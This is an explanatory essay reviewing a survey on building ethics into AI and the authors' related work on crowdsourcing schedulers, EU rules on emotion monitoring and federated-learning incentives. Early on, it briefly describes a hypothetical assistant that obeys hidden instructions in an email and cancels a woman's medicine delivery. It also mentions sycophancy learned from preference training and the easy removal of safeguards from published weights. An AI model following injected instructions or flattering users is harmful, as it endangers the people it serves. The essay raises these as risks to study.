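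In a hypothetical case, an assistant that manages an older woman's appointments reads an email containing hidden instructions and cancels her medicine delivery. One company trained the model, another built the assistant, a third runs the servers, and a clinic recommended the product. Giving agents traceable identities would help establish which one cancelled the delivery and on whose behalf, but it would not settle who owes her compensation, the question Yu and colleagues wanted regulation to answer.

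Miao and her co-authors also wanted AI to explain its decisions in terms of human ethics. They foresaw that a system that keeps learning might make decisions its designers could not understand. They suggested starting with argumentation, in which a program gives reasons for and against a decision, because it suits consequentialist systems. How much to explain would depend on the purpose. A full account helps an investigator afterwards but could overwhelm a user who has to act quickly.

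The companion report lists auditability and legibility as separate principles, which roughly matches this distinction. Neither requires an explanation in ethical terms. Leading developers also increasingly use AI to supervise AI, and the people in charge may struggle to understand the supervising system well enough to check it.

Yu and colleagues suggest giving less detail when the aim is to persuade someone to follow an urgent recommendation. This is risky because the designer of an agent like Miao's virtual nurse could use it to justify leaving out facts that might lead the user to refuse.

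The last direction concerned people who exploit a machine's known ethics. Yu and colleagues imagined an autonomous gun that will not shoot children or unarmed people. A child could disable it by spraying paint over its sensors. They proposed using adversarial game theory to work out how an opponent would respond to each policy before the designer chooses one.

Suppose a delivery robot always stops when somebody blocks its path. It can then wait quietly, which causes a loss of 10 per blocked trip, or sound an alarm, which causes a loss of 12 because the noise startles innocent pedestrians. If people block 1% of trips by accident, the average loss per trip is 0.10 for waiting and 0.12 for the alarm, so waiting looks better. But thieves who learn that the robot always waits might block 20% of trips, which would raise the average loss from waiting to 2.00. If the alarm deters them, its average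 loss stays at 0.12.

The nearest practical problem in 2026 is prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions like those in the woman's email. The 2026 Singapore Consensus makes defences against it a research priority. Prompt injection usually exploits a model's tendency to follow instructions rather than its ethics. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) is closer to the survey's concern, because if a model's moral ratings depend on who the user is, someone could lie about their identity to get a more lenient answer.

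### From written rules to trained values

Most methods in the survey required people to build ethical decision-making by hand, by scoring duties, writing rules or designing a reward. With language models, a developer instead starts by training a model to predict huge amounts of text, from which it learns a lot about how people reason about right and wrong, and also how they lie and threaten. The developer then has to strengthen some of these tendencies and weaken others.

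One way to train a language model is to have people compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict their choices, and reward the first model for answers the second rates highly. Bai and colleagues' *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced some human comparisons with written principles. The model criticises and rewrites its answers according to the principles, and trains on the rewritten versions. It then uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and these comparisons help determine the reward.

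*An Overview of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides methods of implementing ethics into top-down, which turn a theory into rules, bottom-up, which learn from experience, and hybrid, which combine the two. Training a model on stated values is a hybrid method, because people write the values and the model learns from examples how to apply them.

Rewarding a model for answers people prefer can also teach it to flatter them. The 2026 Singapore Consensus prioritizes measuring and preventing this sycophancy, in which a model affirms and reinforces a user's harmful beliefs.

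Other people can also undo a model's trained values and retrain it for harmful uses, if they have the skill and the developer has published its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). The same document describes the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove.

The older methods had one clear advantage in that people could read the rules, as with GenEth. A language model has no such list of its values, so developers have to infer them largely from its behaviour. But the trained model can respond to situations that nobody thought to list.

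### Who has used the survey

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed 117 citations of the survey in June 2026, or about 15 a year. Some works that cite it make little use of its classification.

Wu and colleagues describe all four kinds of method in one sentence, without criticism, and then organise their own discussion differently. They borrow more from the survey's research directions, repeating its warning about self-reported preferences and, almost word for word, its call for "social-systems analysis".

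The survey also directly influenced work at NTU. Zhang (2023), in *Methodology and Tools For Designing Ethical Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a doctoral thesis that Han Yu supervised, reproduces the survey's passage on AGI nearly verbatim, including "still decades away", and goes further by calling fears about AGI "unfounded and merely speculation". One section of the thesis shares its title with the survey's fourth category, on interaction between people and AI, but the thesis is mainly about fairness and explanation. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, the 2024 review of learning methods, lists the survey in its references.

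One part of Zhang's thesis became the paper *Fairness in Design* (Zhang, Shu and Yu, 2023). Miao is not an author. Yu provided the initial direction and edited the drafts, while Zhang and Ying Shu ran the user studies. The paper continues the survey's effort to help developers who know little about ethics. The survey covers machines that make ethical decisions, whereas *Fairness in Design* helps a product team find fairness problems in its own plans. In one exercise, team members imagine a person the product affects and write that person's review of it, with a particular definition of fairness in mind.

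Teams need such discussions because the definitions can conflict. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay. If the lender approves exactly those people, everyone who would repay gets a loan, but the approval rates are 60% and 30%. This violates demographic parity, which requires the same rate for both groups. To equalise the rates, the lender would have to refuse some people who would repay or approve some who would not.

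Zhang and Shu evaluated the tool by asking participants to rate their own abilities before and after using it, including how well they could identify fairness concerns and think from other people's perspectives. Higher ratings could mean that participants had become more confident without becoming more capable.

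## How the group's algorithms divide work, rest and payment

Before and after the survey, Yu, Miao and their co-authors designed algorithms to manage crowdsourced work. If everyone sends tasks to the best-rated workers, those workers become overloaded while others sit idle. In *Mitigating Herding in Hierarchical Crowdsourcing Networks* (2016), Yu, Miao and colleagues call this problem herding and address it using Lyapunov drift, a measure from queueing theory. The drift is the change, from one time step to the next, in half the sum of the squared queue lengths. Squaring makes this sum larger when tasks are concentrated on fewer workers. For example, ten tasks waiting for one worker count as ½ × 10² = 50, compared with ½ × (5² + 5²) = 25 if they are split evenly between two. Keeping the drift low stops backlogs from growing or piling up on a few people. The group's next two algorithms use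 the same measure.

### Who gets the next task

The first is surprise-minimization-value-maximization (SMVM), in which "surprise" means a change in a worker's load and "value" means the expected number of tasks done successfully. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Management for Improving Collective Productivity in Crowdsourcing*, give each worker a score at every time step:

score = σ*r* − *q*

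Here σ is the worker's motivation, *q* is the number of tasks already waiting, and *r* is the worker's reputation, an estimate between 0 and 1 of the chance that the worker will complete a task successfully. The program goes down the ranking and gives each worker with a positive score as many tasks as they could finish by a typical deadline. Any tasks left over wait for the next step.

Suppose σ is 10 for everyone. A worker with a reputation of 0.9 and four tasks waiting scores 5, and an idle worker with a reputation of 0.6 scores 6, so the idle worker comes first. If σ is 20, the scores are 14 and 12, and the busy worker comes first. A higher σ produces better work but longer delays, because the most reliable people get more of the tasks.

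Yu and colleagues tested SMVM in an online game. Each player assigned tasks to ten virtual workers who differed in speed and reliability, while SMVM managed an identical team. Between 2014 and 2016, 1,144 people in Singapore and China completed 9,043 valid sessions. SMVM beat the player in 68% of all sessions and in 83% of those with a medium workload, but in fewer than half when the team was overloaded. Its average score was never lower than the players', because its winning margins were larger than its losing ones. Players who used both reputation and workload to assign tasks, as SMVM does, began to beat it once the workload was high and the most reliable workers were also the slowest.

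The game compares managers of simulated workers, so it can't show how real workers would respond to SMVM or whether they would follow its recommendations.

SMVM is designed to maximise total output. Yu and colleagues write that a crowdsourcing business aims to maximise revenue. They reject criteria such as Pareto optimality, under which nobody can gain without someone else losing, because these normally involve minimising "individual regret", which "interferes with the revenue maximization objective". They say that SMVM maximises "social welfare" instead, but their formula for welfare counts only the tasks they expect workers to complete successfully, and leaves out pay and rest. Workers below a minimum reputation, set at 0.6 in the paper's simulations, get no tasks, so they have no obvious way to improve it.

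### When to work and when to rest

Two years later, the group addressed rest in *Ethically Aligned Opportunistic Scheduling for Productive Laziness* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2019). The paper starts from the rule of thumb that people should work when they are efficient and rest when they are not. Its algorithm, Computational Productive Laziness (CPL), sets how many tasks each worker should do in the next time slot, where zero means rest. CPL is a practical application of the survey's category of ethics in human-AI interaction.

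CPL tracks two queues for each worker. The real backlog, *q*, grows when tasks arrive and shrinks when the worker finishes them. The conceptual queue, *Q*, starts at zero and represents how long tasks have been waiting. If the worker rests while tasks are pending, *Q* grows by *M*, the most tasks the worker can finish in one slot. When the worker finishes tasks, *Q* falls by the number finished, though never below zero.

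The number of tasks finished in a slot is

effort × mood × *M*

rounded down, with effort and mood both between 0 and 1. CPL tries to minimise φ × effort plus the Lyapunov drift of both queues, where φ is the weight on saving effort. Yu and colleagues replace the drift with a simpler upper bound and drop the terms they consider irrelevant to the decision. For each worker, this leaves

effort × [φ − (*q* + *Q*) × mood × *M*]

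The part in square brackets is the Work-Rest Index. If it is positive, any effort makes the total larger, so the worker should rest. If it is negative, more effort makes the total smaller, so the worker should do as much as possible, up to clearing the backlog.

Suppose φ is 50, *M* is 10, the worker's mood stays at 0.5, and eight tasks are waiting with no more to come.

| Slot | *q* | *Q* | Index | Advice |
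|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 50 − 8 × 5 = 10 | Rest |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 50 − 18 × 5 = −40 | Work and finish 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 50 − 8 × 5 = 10 | Rest |
| 4 | 3 | 15 | 50 − 18 × 5 = −40 | Work and finish 3 |

Without *Q*, the index would stay at 10 and the worker would rest until the tasks expired. Affective Crowdsourcing, an earlier method by Yu and three others (not including Miao), had this flaw.

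Resting saves no effort in this example, because eight tasks at a mood of 0.5 take 1.6 slots of full effort whether the worker starts now or later. Resting would help only if the worker's mood improved. At a mood of 1, the same tasks would take 0.8 slots, and the index in the first slot would be −30, so CPL would recommend starting at once. For a persistently unhappy worker whose mood stayed at 0.1, CPL would still recommend four slots of full effort after five of rest, and the worker would finish only one task in each working slot.

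The derivation also has a gap, because Yu and colleagues say they keep the terms that contain the number of tasks finished but drop the term for the growth of *Q*, which depends on whether that number is zero. In slot 1 of the example, working adds 50 for effort and changes the drift by ½ × (3² − 8²) = −27.5, for a total of 22.5. Resting adds nothing for effort but raises *Q* to 10, for a total of 50. The stated objective therefore favours work, while the index recommends rest. CPL may still be a useful rule, but it doesn't solve the problem it was derived from. The missing term penalises resting, so leaving it out tilts the advice towards rest.

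### What the simulation measured

Yu and colleagues simulated 5,547 workers, taking their reputations and maximum outputs from a dataset released by Alibaba. Each worker received a new random mood between 0 and 1 in each of 10,000 slots. SMVM assigned the tasks, which expired if a worker did not finish them within three slots. They compared CPL with four other methods, including a baseline that made everyone work whenever tasks were waiting. The table shows the average share of tasks that expired under the others.

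| Method | When people work | Tasks expired |
|---|---|---|
| Mood threshold | When mood reaches a set level | 29% |
| Mood and workload | When mood and backlog together are high enough | 30% |
| Affective Crowdsourcing | Similar to CPL, but ignores waiting time | 7.5% |
| CPL | When the Work-Rest Index is negative | 5.4% |

On average, CPL achieved 89% of the baseline's completion rate with 69% of its effort. The highest φ gave 78% of the baseline's completions with 53% of the effort, and the lowest gave 99% with 92%. The abstract says that workers "spend 70% of the effort to complete 90% of the tasks", but both figures are relative to the baseline, which is easy to miss. CPL's actual completion rate levelled off at around 85%.

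These results depend heavily on how the model treats mood. Yu and colleagues assume that output is proportional to mood, so a worker whose mood doubles gets twice as much done for the same effort. They cite research that links happiness to productivity, but a link is a much weaker claim than proportionality. The random moods also help CPL, because a simulated worker with a mood of 0.1 has a 90% chance of feeling better in the next slot, whereas a real person's bad mood can last for days.

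The model does not include fatigue. Workers' moods vary randomly regardless of how long they have worked or rested, so the simulation can show that CPL reduces effort but not that rest benefits workers. No real person followed the schedule. Yu and colleagues planned to test CPL on a crowdsourcing platform, which would be a much better way to learn whether rest helps.

CPL improves output per unit of effort. In their equations, total output is the sum of what individuals finish, but they claim that CPL makes collective productivity "larger than the sum of individual productivity".

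### Who controls the schedule?

It is unclear who sets φ. Yu and colleagues first say that the system's operators can set it, but when they discuss the results they treat it as a worker's own preference for rest. They also write that more emphasis on wellbeing should lead to more effort, which is the opposite of φ's effect in their formula. Workers who choose φ have some control over their schedules, but a platform that chooses it can set it close to zero and make almost any backlog a reason to work.

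Using the same φ for everyone would also treat people unequally. In slot 1 of the example, a worker with the same mood and backlog who could finish 20 tasks per slot would have an index of 50 − 8 × 10 = −30, so that person would have to work while the slower colleague rested.

Yu and colleagues argue that CPL handles workers who misreport their mood better because it takes waiting time into account. That may be true of small lies, but someone who always reports a mood of zero has an index equal to φ, however long the tasks have waited, so CPL will never recommend that they work. Paying by the task would discourage this, but it would also penalise workers who honestly report a low mood. They would finish fewer tasks and let more expire. If the platform also used SMVM, their reputations would probably fall and they would then get less work.

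### The law on monitoring mood

Yu and colleagues suggest measuring workers' mood either by having them report it or by using software to infer it from their faces. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for "medical or safety reasons" (Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace*, 2025). The ban covers only inferences from biometric data. The European Commission's examples include facial expressions and typing patterns (Lewis Silkin, *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices*, 2025).

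The ban does not cover fatigue detection, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, so a system that detects when a driver is falling asleep could be legal. A system that infers the driver's mood to plan a more productive shift is probably illegal, even if it recommends rest.

That ban does not cover self-reported mood, but the European Union's Platform Work Directive does. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process "any personal data on the emotional or psychological state" of the people who work through them, whether or not they are employees. Workers cannot waive this protection by consenting (Taylor Wessing, 2024). A platform that ran CPL as published would break this rule.

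A platform could infer a worker's mood score from CPL's advice even if CPL, which can run as a separate program for each worker, kept the score on the worker's own phone. For example, if the platform knows that a worker has eight tasks waiting and can finish at most ten per slot, an instruction to do five means that the worker's mood is at least 0.5 and below 0.6. The directive also forbids platforms from processing personal data to infer someone's emotional state.

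Under the directive, platforms must tell workers which main parameters an automated system uses and how much each one matters. SMVM's formula is short enough to make this easy. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict or suspend an account, and SMVM's automatic reputation cut-off, which stops a worker from getting tasks, could well count as such a decision.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, as Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. The AI Act's separate duties for high-risk systems, which include some used in employment, will apply from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

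### Paying people who share data

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stay with their separate owners. For example, several hospitals could each train a copy on their own records and send only the changes in its parameters to a coordinator, which would combine them. The hospitals pay for staff and computing straight away, but the model may not earn anything for years. The coordinator must decide how to divide whatever money is available in the meantime.

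*A Sustainable Incentive Scheme for Federated Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents the Federated Learning Incentivizer, which divides a budget among data owners to increase the federation's total utility while reducing inequality in what they receive and how long they wait for it. Miao is not among the paper's eight authors, though the method can be mistaken for her work because Han Yu is the first author. *Fairness and Privacy in Federated Learning and Their Implications in Healthcare* (2023) describes a related idea, "regret fairness", as reducing both participants' waiting time and the gap between what they expect and what they have received.

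Suppose two hospitals have each spent 100. The first has received 70 so far and the second nothing, and the coordinator has 60 to hand out. An equal split would leave shortfalls of 0 and 70. Giving all 60 to the second hospital would leave closer shortfalls of 30 and 40. If the first hospital had waited far longer for its money, that would strengthen its claim.

In comparisons with five other payment schemes, the Incentivizer attracted high-quality data owners and achieved the highest expected revenue. This seems to conflict with the 2017 paper's claim that concern for individual regret hinders revenue. The likely explanation is that data owners can refuse to join a federation that treats them badly. Crowdsourced workers can leave too, but SMVM takes each worker's motivation as given, so unfair treatment can't drive them away in its model.

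Miao did co-author other work on incentives for federated learning, including a paper on connected vehicles. She is third of seven authors on Lim, Xiong and colleagues' *Hierarchical Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Machine Learning in Mobile Networks* (2020), which covers two levels of payment. Workers use their phones or other devices to collect data for model owners, who train a shared model together.

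At the lower level, a model owner doesn't know how much it costs each worker to collect data. Lim and colleagues use contract theory to design a set of contracts that leads workers to reveal this. Suppose collecting a sample costs some workers 1 and others 2, and the owner offers to pay either 16 for ten samples or 9 for four. A low-cost worker gains 6 from the larger contract and 5 from the smaller, so chooses the larger. A high-cost worker would lose 4 on the larger but gain 1 on the smaller, so chooses the smaller. Because each worker gains most by choosing according to their true costs, the owner can infer those costs from the choice.

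At the upper level, model owners form groups, and each owner's reward depends on how much it adds to its group. If a group would earn 100 without an owner and 110 with it, that owner's marginal contribution is 10. Owners who add nothing get no reward, which deters free-riding. Lim and colleagues solve the workers' contracts first, then use the results to work out which groups of owners would be stable.

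One of the paper's aims is fairness, but only to model owners and only in the sense of rewarding them for what they contribute. Even this kind of fairness can be hard to apply. If two owners hold identical data, whichever joins second adds nothing, although neither is less deserving. *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (2020) lists several ways of sharing payoffs, including equal division and schemes that depend on the order in which participants join or leave.

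The contracts are meant to be incentive compatible, which means that each worker does best by choosing the contract intended for them. This does not guarantee a fair wage. In the standard theory, an owner who wants to keep as much money as possible pays the workers with the highest costs, who might be those with the oldest phones, only enough to cover their costs.
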